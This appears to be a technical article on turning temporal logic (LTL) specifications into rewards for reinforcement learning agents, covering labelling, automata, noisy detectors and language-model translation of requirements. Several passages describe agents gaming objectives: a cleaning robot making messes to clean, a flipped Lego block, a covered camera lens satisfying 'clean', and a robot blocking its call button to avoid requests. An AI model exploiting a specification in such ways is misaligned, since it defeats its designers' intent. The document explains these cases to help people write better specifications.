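# Temporal logic specifications for reinforcement learning: from formulas to rewards, and the need to state the whole task in advance

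## Background: rewards, temporal logic and the problem of stating a task

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent, such as a robot or a program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring more reward. A person usually writes the reward by hand. With a temporal logic specification, the designer instead writes a formula about the order of events, for example "fetch the parcel, then bring it to the desk, and keep off the wet floor until then", and a conversion procedure turns the formula into a reward or a set of smaller training problems. The usual language for such formulas is linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists took up in the 1970s to check programs.

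### Environment, policy and reward

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For a robot in an office, a state might record the robot's position on a floor grid, and an action might be a move to a neighbouring square. In RL the agent does not know the probabilities, so it has to learn what its actions do by trying them, in the real building or in a simulator.

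A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP generates runs, which are sequences of states and actions, some likelier than others. A reward function attaches a number to each pair of state and action, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the numbers that arrive later. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises the expected discounted sum

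J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it lies one step ahead and for about 0.35 if it lies ten steps ahead. Discounting keeps the sum finite on a run that never stops, and the convergence proofs for standard RL algorithms rely on it. It also makes the agent impatient, which causes trouble when the task is to get somewhere eventually.

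### Labels, traces and formulas

A formula is built from propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at a given moment. A labelling function maps each state of the environment to the set of propositions that are true there. Applying this function to each state of a run in order gives the trace, which is a sequence of these sets.

The example throughout is an office robot described by three propositions: p (the robot picks up the parcel), d (the robot is at the desk) and w (the robot is on the wet floor). If the robot rolls down a corridor, picks up the parcel, rolls on and arrives at the desk, the trace is { }, {p}, { }, {d}. The trace omits the robot's speed, its route and any chair it knocked over, because no proposition covers them.

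LTL has three logical connectives and four temporal operators for building formulas from propositions. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

| Formula | True at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| not φ | φ is false at that step | not w: the robot is off the wet floor now |
| φ and ψ | both are true at that step | p and d: the robot picks up the parcel at the desk |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true at that step | d or w: the robot is at the desk, on the wet floor, or both |
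| X φ (next) | φ is true one step later | X d: the robot will be at the desk after one more step |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true now or at some later step | F p: sooner or later the robot picks up the parcel |
| G φ (always) | φ is true now and at every later step | G (not w): the robot never touches the wet floor |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that one | (not w) U d: the robot reaches the desk and stays dry on the way |

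A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the trace's first step. The temporal operators X and U are enough, since F φ is short for "true U φ" and G φ for "not F not φ" (Vardi, 2008, *From Church and Prior to PSL*). Many papers write ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G.

The until operator requires ψ to hold at some point, so a robot that stays dry forever but never reaches the desk violates "(not w) U d". It does not require φ to hold at the step where ψ comes true, so a puddle at the desk would not violate the formula.

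*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) expresses each of the standard RL exercises as a single short formula. Driving an underpowered car to the top of a hill is F top. Balancing a pole on a cart is G (not dropped). Collecting a taxi passenger and then delivering them is F (collected and F delivered), and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is F G upright.

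### The office robot's task

The robot must pick up the parcel, then reach the desk, and stay off the wet floor until it has delivered:

(not w) U (p and ((not w) U d)).

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner part, (not w) U d, describes the second leg, where the robot must reach the desk and stay dry until then. Joining it to p makes this leg start at the step where the robot picks up the parcel. The outer until covers the first leg, on which the robot must also stay dry.

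The trace { }, {p}, { }, {d} satisfies the formula. The trace { }, {d}, {p}, { } does not yet satisfy it, because the robot visited the desk before it had the parcel. That visit neither counts as a delivery nor prevents a later one. The trace {p}, {w}, {d} permanently violates the formula, because the robot touched the wet floor between pickup and delivery. The formula sets no conditions after delivery, so the robot may then cross the wet floor.

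A designer who dislikes that last behaviour might add "and G (not w)". Under the original formula, success is certain once the robot reaches the desk with the parcel fetched and the floor avoided, and the episode can stop. With the addition, the task has no end, because a finite stretch of behaviour can prove that the robot has broken G (not w) but not that it has kept it. Even after delivering the parcel and keeping dry for a year, the robot can still fail the next day.

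Classical LTL describes endless traces, but much of RL runs in episodes that stop. A version called LTLf covers these, with the same formulas but a last step. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* shows that this changes the meaning of some formulas sharply. At the last step, X φ is false for every φ because there is no next step, so "X d" and "X (not d)" are both false there. Combinations of G and F change more. On an endless trace, G F d means that the robot keeps returning to the desk forever, while F G d means that from some point on it never leaves. On a finite trace, both mean only that the robot is at the desk at the last step. A patrol task written as G F d would therefore accept a robot that idled until the end of the episode and was at the desk only at the last step.

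The choice makes little difference for the parcel task, because success can be confirmed within finitely many steps under either reading. It is much more important for the version with G (not w), because under LTLf the robot only has to stay dry until the episode ends.

### The quantity to maximise

A single run either satisfies a formula or does not. Because the environment is random, a policy can satisfy the formula on some runs and not on others. The policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run produces a trace that makes the formula true. Learning from a specification means looking for the policy with the highest satisfaction probability.

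This goal can be very different from maximising the discounted reward. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), gives an example with four states. From the start, the first action leads to the target with probability 0.5 and to a dead end otherwise. The second action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the target with a small probability ε at each step. For the formula F target, the first action has a satisfaction probability of 0.5, and the second has a satisfaction probability of 1 because the agent eventually reaches the target. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for every step spent at the target and discounts with γ = 0.9. If ε is 0.01, the expected discounted reward is 4.5 for the first action and only about 0.74 for the second, so an agent trained on this reward takes the first action.

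Whether that is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. Satisfaction probability is also odd, because it doesn't account for how long the task takes. Suppose the short route past the puddle carries a 5 per cent risk of skidding into it, and a detour carries a 1 per cent risk. The best policy for the parcel formula takes the detour, whether it lasts a minute or an hour.

### Why the reward needs memory

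A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express some tasks. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of going from a place s to a place t and then back to s. Halfway along the corridor between them, a step towards t is progress on the way out but a mistake on the way back. A reward that depends only on the position and the step must have the same value in both cases. A policy that depends only on the current position has a similar problem, because it cannot send the robot towards t on the first leg and towards s on the second.

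The parcel task has this structure too. If the state holds only the robot's position, the robot gets the reward for being at the desk whether or not it has fetched the parcel. We can fix this by adding one bit to the state that records whether the robot has picked up the parcel. The reward can then depend on the current state alone.

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) addresses rewards that depend on history. In its example, an agent should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for it. Even a simple goal can require history. An agent rewarded at every step in the goal state has a reason to stay there, and rewarding only its first arrival requires a record of whether it has arrived before. Adding the right history to the state by hand is difficult, particularly if the enlarged state space is to stay small. The paper therefore lets the designer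 attach rewards to formulas of a temporal logic and gives an algorithm that adds the history automatically.

Their logic describes the past, since a reward should depend on what has already happened. The algorithm splits each formula into a part about the current step and a part about the previous one. For example, "Somebody has asked for coffee" is true now exactly when somebody asks now or the sentence was already true a step ago. The agent therefore needs to store only the truth values of a few such sentences, updated at each step, rather than its whole past. Later methods usually get the same memory from an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the trace.

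Memory also matters when the task is to avoid something. Littman and colleagues give an example with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, γ = 0.8, and a penalty for each step in a bad state. Action a₁ takes the agent through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ takes it to the goal without entering a bad state with probability 1 − p, and traps it in a bad state forever with probability p. The designer wants to maximize the chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. That chance is zero for a₁ and 1 − p for a₂, so a₂ is the right choice for any p below 1.

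Any penalty above 0.16 makes the agent choose a₂ when p is 0.1, but no penalty does when p is 0.3. An endless stay in a bad state counts as 1/(1 − γ) = 5 discounted visits, so a₂ leads to 5p bad visits on average, while a₁ leads to one. Once p exceeds 0.2, a heavier penalty therefore counts against a₂ more than a₁. The formula (not bad) U goal ranks the two actions correctly at every p, so the designer never has to retune it when the floor gets more slippery. A reward could produce the same ranking by penalizing only the first bad step, but it would then have to depend on whether a bad step had already occurred.

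### From hand-written rewards to logic

Designers also had a more practical complaint, that agents exploit rewards. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, argued for logic using the example of a robot that cleans an office. If the designer rewards the robot for each mess it cleans up, it may learn to make a mess first. Suppose the office has one mess, each cleanup earns 1, and γ = 0.9. A robot that wipes up the mess and stops collects 1, while one that goes on to spill and wipe on alternate steps collects 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3.

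The robot comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which used the name reward hacking for cases where an objective has an easy solution that "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Russell and Norvig had already warned, in a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), that an agent judged by the amount of dirt it cleans up will bring dirt in every morning.

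Trained agents do behave like this. DeepMind (2020) collected around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. The problem persists, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue".

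The mess-making robot is a good argument against rewarding events one at a time, but a weaker one for temporal logic in particular. A formula such as F G clean, meaning that from some point on the office stays clean, removes the incentive to make messes because it is false of any run in which the robot keeps spilling. But Russell and Norvig's own remedy was to measure how clean the floor is, and a reward for a clean floor at each step would do that without any logic. The formula also does not prevent the other tricks that Amodei and colleagues listed for their robot, such as disabling its own vision so that it finds no messes. If the labelling function takes "clean" from the robot's camera, a robot with a covered lens satisfies F G clean. A formula also covers only what its author thought to include.

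Jothimurugan and colleagues make a better argument, which is that a hand-written reward must both define the task and guide the learner towards it, and a change made for one purpose can spoil the other. For a warehouse robot, the designer must decide when to give a reward, how large the collision penalty should be relative to the reward for a delivery, and how often to give feedback. Each decision alters the behaviour the robot learns. The formula F goal and G (not obstacle) defines success before anyone chooses any reward values. The designer must still find a reward from which the agent can learn, but can now check that reward against the formula.

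### How the field came about

Temporal logic began in philosophy. In Vardi's account, its modern founder was Arthur Prior, whose interest in free will and foreknowledge led him to publish in 1957 a logic of "sometime in the future" and "sometime in the past". In his 1968 dissertation, Hans Kamp added two-place operators such as "until", which make the logic strictly more expressive.

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) brought temporal logic to computing. Proofs of correctness had mostly dealt with programs that start, compute something and stop. Pnueli pointed out that halting is abnormal for an operating system. Its users need a guarantee about behaviour that continues indefinitely, for instance that whenever a request arrives the system eventually grants it, or G (if request then F grant). The paper's only basic operators were F and G; LTL today also has X and U.

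Nearly two decades later, Bacchus and colleagues applied temporal logic to rewards, but for planning, where the designer already knows the transition probabilities. Methods for agents learning in an unknown environment followed from about 2014. That year, Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu published a learning algorithm with formal guarantees for an agent that knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Between 2016 and 2019, several groups, many of them in robotics, proposed ways to turn formulas into rewards. During this period, Littman and colleagues argued that rewards are excellent for controlling an agent's behaviour but difficult to use for specifying it, so designers need an intermediate language.

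## Writing the formula and connecting its propositions to the environment

### Choosing the propositions

The designer first chooses the propositions, because a formula can only distinguish runs that differ in the truth of at least one of them. *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) uses propositions such as "got wood", "used the factory" and "is night" for a grid world based on Minecraft. A person can write any number of tasks with these propositions without knowing how the agent represents its state.

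Each proposition should state a single fact in positive form. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), who reviewed 450 formulas written by language models, give this advice in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. A single proposition for "delivered the parcel without touching the wet floor" would hide a condition about order in the labelling code, and no other task could reuse the proposition. If "connected" and "not connected" are separate propositions, a faulty labelling function can make both true at once.

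The designer also has to decide whether a proposition marks an event or a lasting condition. In the office example, p marks an event and is true only at the step where the robot picks up the parcel. The formula F (p and F d) is therefore true of a run in which the robot picks up the parcel, drops it in the corridor and arrives at the desk without it. With a proposition h for "the robot is carrying the parcel", the designer could write F (h and d), which is false of that run.

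### Building the labelling function

Next, each proposition needs code or a device to determine when it is true. This is easy in a simulator, because the program can read the exact state. *SpecRLBench*, a set of 19 test environments by Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), compares a robot's position with the boundaries of coloured regions, and for a robot arm it checks what the arm is touching. Even exact labels depend on how the designer defines each proposition. If "at the desk" means within a metre of it, a robot that drives past at 90 centimetres is counted as having made its delivery.

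A physical robot cannot observe the exact state, so its labels come from sensors, such as a scale in the tray that weighs the parcel, or from classifiers trained to recognise a wet floor in camera images. Both sometimes produce wrong labels.

### Standard patterns

Designers rarely write a formula from scratch, because most tasks combine a few patterns. The table shows these patterns for the office robot, using two new propositions, m (the robot picks up the mail) and c (someone presses the robot's call button). The formula "φ implies ψ" is false at a step only if φ is true and ψ is false at that step.

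| Pattern | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | F d | get to the desk at some point |
| Avoid | G (not w) | never touch the wet floor |
| Reach while avoiding | (not w) U d | get to the desk and stay dry on the way |
| Sequence | F (p and F d) | fetch the parcel, then go to the desk |
| Either order, then a last step | F (p and F d) and F (m and F d) | fetch parcel and mail in any order; one visit to the desk is enough if it comes after both |
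| Response | G (c implies F d) | after every call, come to the desk sooner or later |
| Recurrence | G F d | keep returning to the desk forever |
| Persistence | F G d | from some point on, stay at the desk |

Larger tasks join patterns with "and" or nest them. One task from Guo and colleagues, (G F blue) and (G F green) and G (not (yellow or magenta)), is to patrol between blue and green while avoiding yellow and magenta. Another, (not green) U ((blue or magenta) and ((not green) U yellow)), has the same structure as the parcel formula, with green in place of the wet floor.

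### Testing the formula on traces

Before training, the designer should write a few traces that ought to satisfy the formula and a few that ought to violate it, then evaluate the formula on each. This takes minutes and catches the following three mistakes, which are easy to miss when reading the formula.

A designer who wants the parcel brought to the desk might write F p and F d, but this formula does not fix the order. The trace {d}, { }, {p} satisfies it, although the robot went to the desk with nothing and then picked up the parcel and kept it. An agent trained on this formula has no reason to prefer the right order, and if the desk is on the way to the parcel, it will probably learn the wrong one. The formula F (p and F d) is false on this trace because the robot does not visit the desk at or after the pickup. However, it is true on the one-step trace {p, d}, where the parcel was already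 on the desk. To exclude that case, the designer can write F (p and X F d), which requires the visit to come at a later step.

**The agent prevents the request.** The response formula G (c implies F d) is true of the trace { }, { }, { } and so on forever, because c is never true, so the implication never fails. This is called vacuous satisfaction. It is correct when nobody calls, but the robot can also cause it by parking in front of the call button. Training favours blocking the button. If a robot that answers calls gets stuck on 2 per cent of days, its probability of satisfying the formula on a given day is 0.98, while that of a robot that blocks the button is 1.

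The response tasks in *SpecRLBench* include the condition G F trigger, so an agent that avoids the trigger fails. This works because the trigger is a coloured region that the agent can visit. If the calls come from people, G F c makes the robot fail if people stop calling, and gives it a reason to provoke calls. A designer could instead add a proposition for "the robot is blocking the button" and require that it is never true, although this rules out only the trick that the designer thought of.

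**Two requirements may conflict.** Suppose the robot must fetch a mop and stay off the wet floor until it has the mop. With k for "the robot picks up the mop", the formula is (not w) U k. If the mop stands in the middle of the wet floor, every run that reaches it crosses the wet floor first, as in { }, {w}, {w}, {k, w}, and violates the formula. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 when the formula becomes satisfied and 0 otherwise, so here every policy earns 0. A robot that stops at the edge of the puddle gets the same reward as one that keeps driving through it, so the agent has no reason to meet even one of the two requirements.

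The designer sees only a learning curve that stays at zero, which also happens when a task is possible but too hard for the agent to complete by chance. A satisfiability checker, a program that searches for a trace that makes a formula true, would find the contradiction in "F w and G (not w)". It would miss this problem, because the trace { }, {k} satisfies the formula and only the layout of the office rules that trace out. At least one of the good test traces should therefore come from a run that the robot can perform, such as one the designer steers by hand in the simulator.

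### What a wrong label does

A detector that is almost always right can still be wrong on many of the occasions when it reports something. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work this out for an office of 9 by 12 squares, two of which hold coffee machines. The detector is right 99 per cent of the time, both when the robot is at a machine and when it is not. If the robot could equally well be on any square, the probability that it is at a machine when the detector fires is

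0.99 × 2/108 ÷ (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

About one report in three is false, simply because there are so many squares where a false alarm can occur.

A single false report can spoil the rest of the run. The agent tracks its progress with an automaton, or with a reward machine, which is an automaton that also outputs rewards as it changes state. If the detector wrongly reports p, the automaton moves to the stage "parcel fetched" and stays there. The robot then drives to the desk without the parcel, and the automaton records a delivery. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) contains an example with labels so wrong that no reward machine could reproduce the true rewards. This happens when, for example, a detector never detects the coffee machine. Runs with and without coffee then produce the same trace, though only the run with coffee should be rewarded.

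How the agent handles doubtful labels also matters. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compared three methods. The first takes the most likely label as fact. The second keeps a probability for each stage of the task and treats every new label as independent evidence. The third trains a neural network to estimate the stage from the whole history of the run. In the paper's gold-mining task, the agent must dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. In the traffic task, it must fetch a package without running a red light, and its only camera faces forward. In the kitchen task, it must make sure three chores are done, but it cannot see which, if any, are already done until it enters the kitchen.

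| Task | Likeliest label as fact | Independent evidence | Estimate from whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs up pyrite and takes it to the depot | digs in the same place again and again | digs in several places |
| Traffic light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | goes in and does the chores | wanders about outside | goes in and does the chores |

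The failures follow from the probabilities involved. When the agent reverses through the junction it cannot see the light, and the light is red less than half the time, so the most likely label is always "no violation". In the kitchen, each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done at the start. If the agent treats each step as independent evidence, then after t steps it calculates a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ that a given chore has been done at some point. After ten steps outside the door, that probability is 98 per cent, although nothing has changed and the agent has seen nothing.

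During training, the rewards in these experiments came from the true labels, so the agents failed only because they misjudged their own progress. Outside a simulator, a designer often has to compute the reward from the noisy labels too. An agent would then earn reward for reversing through red lights, and more training would make it worse. The method that estimates progress from the whole history did well on every task, but it needs training runs marked with the true stage of that particular task. Li and colleagues used 2,000 such episodes in each environment with image or sensor input.

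Parac and colleagues study a harder problem, in which the agent does not know the reward machine and has to infer it from noisy labels while it learns to act. Their method keeps a probability for each stage and gives less weight to doubtful traces when it infers the machine. They tested it in the office grid with detectors that were right 100, 90 or 80 per cent of the time, usually with noise in only one detector. It solved all three office tasks at 100 and 90 per cent accuracy, but at 80 per cent it did worse on the hardest, which required visiting four places in order. An earlier method that assumes the labels are correct did well without noise and much worse with it.

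These noise levels are milder than they sound. On the grid with two coffee machines, a detector must be correct about 99.5 per cent of the time for four in five of its reports to be right. Noise reduces performance most on long tasks. With 80 per cent detectors, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. If each report is right with probability 0.8, five consecutive reports are all correct only about a third of the time.

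The same work replaced the artificial noise with simple trained classifiers. Their average F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed events and is 1 for a perfect classifier, ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 depending on the proposition. With these classifiers, agents did not perform well even when they had the correct reward machine from the start, so a designer with a correct formula and mediocre classifiers should improve the classifiers first.

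*DeepDFA*, by Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), starts without a detector. The designer supplies the automaton, and the agent learns from images what the automaton's symbols mean. A neural network turns each image into a probability for each symbol, and the automaton, written as a fixed table of numbers inside the larger network, turns these into a probability for each stage. The system uses the stage probabilities to predict the reward, then adjusts the image network to reduce the difference between the predicted reward and the one the agent received. In tests on image sequences and RL, the method outperformed standard networks for sequences, including transformers.

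The method doesn't need a label at every step, but it does need a reliable source of rewards, so someone or something must still judge whether each run succeeded. Rewards also cannot determine the meaning of every proposition. In one task that Umili and colleagues describe, the agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem in any order, then reach a door, and avoid lava throughout. The pickaxe and the gem have the same role in the formula, so the network could swap them without affecting the reward. The swap is harmless in this task but becomes a problem if the designer reuses the network for a task in which only the gem counts.

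### Objects and quantities

Propositions are awkward when a task refers to particular objects or to amounts. Suppose a warehouse robot must pick up item H123, but only if it weighs less than 10 kilograms. In ordinary LTL, the designer needs a proposition for exactly this condition, and new code for each new item or weight limit. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do It for HER* that such hand-written code is prone to error and makes the formula harder to interpret, because the real condition is hidden in the code.

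They use a first-order extension of LTLf, the version of LTL for runs that end, in which a formula can contain the condition itself:

(x − xₒ)² + (y − yₒ)² < r² and item = "H123" and weight < 10.

Here (x, y) is the robot's position, (xₒ, yₒ) is the object's, and r is the distance that counts as having reached it. A general-purpose solver that handles both arithmetic and logic checks whether the condition is true at each step. The designer can change the item or the limit by editing the formula, and a reader can see what "reached" means. The robot still has to measure its position and weigh the item, so sensor noise remains.

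The extension also allows quantifiers such as "for every parcel" and comparisons between a value now and its value one step later. These features can produce formulas that a solver cannot decide, so Olivieri and colleagues use a restricted part of the logic that still translates into an automaton.

### Translating from natural language

Language models can now write the formula from an English description. Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and checked the results by hand. On the first try, the share of correct formulas ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. With five tries, each model produced at least one correct formula for 87 to 93 per cent of the requirements, but the extra tries only help if someone can tell which formula is correct.

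Only two formulas had faulty syntax, so a grammar checker would have caught almost none of the errors. The most common faults were a missing part of the requirement (32 cases), a badly formed proposition (29), a formula that can be true when the requirement is violated (23) and a missing temporal operator (18). Only 17 per cent of translations were correct for one requirement, which permitted manual override except under two named conditions. The models often wrote formulas that permitted override when neither condition held but did not forbid it when either did.

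The error rate depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.2 had the best first-try results in Newcomb and Ochoa's study, but *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) reports that it got 50 to 65 per cent of its LTL translations wrong on a different benchmark. It did worst on the formulas with the least nesting. A published accuracy figure is therefore not a reliable guide to accuracy on a different kind of requirement. The models in both studies date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

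Finding the propositions is often easier for a model than combining them into a correct formula. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested an older model, GPT-4o, on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model picked out 98.5 per cent of the propositions but produced what the paper calls "silent failures", formulas with valid syntax and the wrong meaning. One formula required an output at the moment the system entered a mode, although the original requirement did not. Smaller models have trouble even finding the propositions. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), GPT-4o-mini scored between 63 and 69 per cent at this task on three new sets of sentences, and GPT-4.1-mini scored between 93 and 97 per cent.

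Several systems try to catch wrong translations before anyone uses them. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) takes a fixed list of propositions with descriptions, has several generators each write a formula, rejects invalid ones and compares the rest as automata. This comparison ignores differences in how the formulas are written. If two automata disagree, one always accepts some trace that the other rejects, and the designer can decide which verdict is right. Sometimes both formulas are reasonable. *LTLGuard* (2026) gives examples of requirements that have several readings, each with a different formula, and no translator can choose between them without asking the designer.

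Other systems reject uncertain translations or ask the user for help. *SCP-NL2TL* accepts only translations that score high enough to keep the risk of an error below a limit the user sets. With a limit of 5 per cent, the measured risk on its most deeply nested formulas was 4.8 per cent. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), with a target of 99 per cent, translated 99.2 per cent of its test tasks correctly and asked for help in fewer than one case in 200. The test tasks came from the same collection as the examples used to calibrate the system, so these figures do not apply to a different kind of task.

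### Whether people notice a wrong formula

All of this assumes that somebody can recognise a wrong formula, and the evidence is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numbers and time limits. Participants had to say whether each one guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or could not be met by any plan. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "guarantees a win" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

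Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous mistake. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Experience with formal methods helped somewhat, but presenting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that called temporal logic specifications interpretable, and none had tested this on people other than their own authors.

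Writing formulas seems to be harder than reading them. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave LTL exercises to three successive classes of students and to 29 researchers who already knew the logic. Participants made the most errors when translating English into LTL. The project began after a speaker at a talk on robot planning made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience noticed.

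Breaking a formula into smaller pieces may make it easier to understand. In a study reported in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), readers correctly answered 86 per cent of questions about formulas arranged in levels, taking 47 seconds per question, compared with 65 per cent and 78 seconds for ordinary formulas. The researchers left out respondents who did badly, so a typical reader would probably score lower on both kinds of formula. The two kinds also did not mean exactly the same thing.

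These results are a good reason to test a formula on traces instead of relying on reading it, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The designer then only has to label the robot's runs as good or bad, and a program can check whether the good runs satisfy the formula and the bad ones violate it.

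## Turning a finite task into a reward: automata and reward machines

RL algorithms maximise numerical rewards, so they can't use a formula until someone converts it into rewards. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual conversion in four steps: translate the formula into an automaton, combine the automaton with the environment, attach rewards to the combination, and run an off-the-shelf RL algorithm on it.

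The conversion is simplest for tasks that a finite run can complete, whose formulas logicians call co-safe. A formula is co-safe if it uses only X, F, U, "and" and "or", and applies "not" only to single propositions. Any trace that satisfies such a formula does so within finitely many steps. The parcel formula, (not w) U (p and ((not w) U d)), meets this condition, but G (not w) does not. On endless traces, a task like G F d needs a different machine, a Büchi automaton.

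### From the formula to an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of accepting states and a transition function. It reads the trace one label at a time, where a label is the set of propositions true at that step. For every state and label, the transition function gives exactly one next state. The automaton accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state.

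The parcel formula needs four states: start, carrying, done and failed. Only "done" is accepting.

| Current state | Label | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | p and d | done |
| start | p, but neither d nor w | carrying |
| start | neither p nor w | start |
| start | w, unless p and d are both true | failed |
| carrying | d | done |
| carrying | w but not d | failed |
| carrying | neither d nor w | carrying |
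| done or failed | anything | no change |

On the trace { }, {p}, { }, {d}, the automaton goes through the states start, carrying, carrying and done. On {p}, {w}, {d}, it moves to carrying and then to failed, where it stays even though the robot later reaches the desk. The state "carrying" means only that a pickup has happened, so the automaton stays there even if the robot drops the parcel.

Software can build the table from the formula. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) describes two established tools for formulas on finite traces. SPOT treats the formula as one about infinite traces and trims the resulting automaton, while MONA starts from a translation into first-order logic.

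### Rewriting the formula after each step

A second route to the same four states is progression, which Toro Icarte and colleagues used for their Minecraft tasks. After each step, a program rewrites the formula to what remains to be done. It replaces each proposition that applies to the current step by true or false, turns X φ into φ, and handles "until" with the rule

prog(φ U ψ) = prog(ψ) or (prog(φ) and (φ U ψ)).

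In words, either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the whole formula must hold from the next step on. A trace satisfies the original formula exactly when the trace from the next step on satisfies the rewritten one.

Call the parcel formula Φ. If the first label is { }, the robot has made no progress and broken no rule, so the remaining formula is still Φ. If the label is {p}, the rule gives

((not w) U d) or Φ.

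The second half is redundant, because any run that satisfies Φ from here also stays dry until it reaches the desk. The remaining formula is (not w) U d, the second leg. From there, {d} gives true, {w} gives false and { } leaves it unchanged. The remaining formulas Φ, (not w) U d, true and false correspond to start, carrying, done and failed.

A program can find all the states in advance by progressing the formula through every possible label, then doing the same to each new formula until nothing new appears. It has to simplify the formulas as it goes, because if it left in the redundant second half above, it would list the same stage of the task twice under different names.

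### How large the automaton can get

The parcel automaton is small, but some short formulas require very large automata. Suppose the robot must collect k items in any order and then go to the desk. The automaton must record which items the robot already has, so it needs a state for each of the 2ᵏ subsets, plus one for "done". Two items require 5 states and ten require 1,025, although each item adds only one clause to the formula.

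In the worst case, the number of states in the deterministic automaton is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* shows where each exponential arises. Their method first builds a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same label. Each of its states is a set of subformulas still to be fulfilled, so n subformulas give up to 2ⁿ states. Each state of the deterministic automaton is then a set of states that the nondeterministic one could be in, which gives up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ states.

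The task "be at the desk at the tenth step from the end" illustrates the second blow-up. A nondeterministic automaton can guess when that step has come and count down, using 11 states. A deterministic one cannot guess, so it must track whether the robot was at the desk at each of the last ten steps, which takes 1,024 states.

Progression does not avoid this growth. Toro Icarte and colleagues warn that the number of remaining formulas can be exponential in the length of the original. This understates the worst case, because progression always produces at least as many formulas as the smallest deterministic automaton has states. They report that the problem did not arise in practice. Their ten Minecraft tasks produced 27 formulas in total when each task fixed the order of its steps, and 34 when the order was partly free.

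De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues show in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that translating formulas about the past into automata avoids one of the two exponential blow-ups. A designer could therefore write the parcel task as a condition on the moment of delivery: the robot is at the desk, it has picked up the parcel, and it was dry at every earlier step. For ordinary LTL, the double exponential is unavoidable in the worst case, so *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) aims to make the translation more efficient in practice by shrinking the intermediate automata.

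### The product MDP

The product MDP gives the agent the memory the task requires. Its states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state s and an automaton state u. When action a takes the environment from s to s′, the automaton reads the label of s′ and moves from u to its next state u′. The product therefore moves from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with probability P(s′ | s, a).

In an office of 108 squares, the product has 4 × 108 = 432 states. The learner doesn't need to list them or know the transition probabilities. At each step, the simulator returns the new position, the labelling function returns the label, and the program looks up the next automaton state in the table. The automaton must also read the label of the starting position before the first move, or it will miss a parcel that the robot starts beside.

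The simplest reward is 1 when the automaton enters "done" and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends when the automaton reaches "done" or "failed". Suppose the robot needs three moves to reach the parcel and four more to reach the desk, with no risk on the way. The reward comes on the seventh move and is discounted six times, so with γ = 0.9 the value at the start is 0.9⁶ = 0.531. Just after the pickup, with four moves left, the value is 0.9³ = 0.729.

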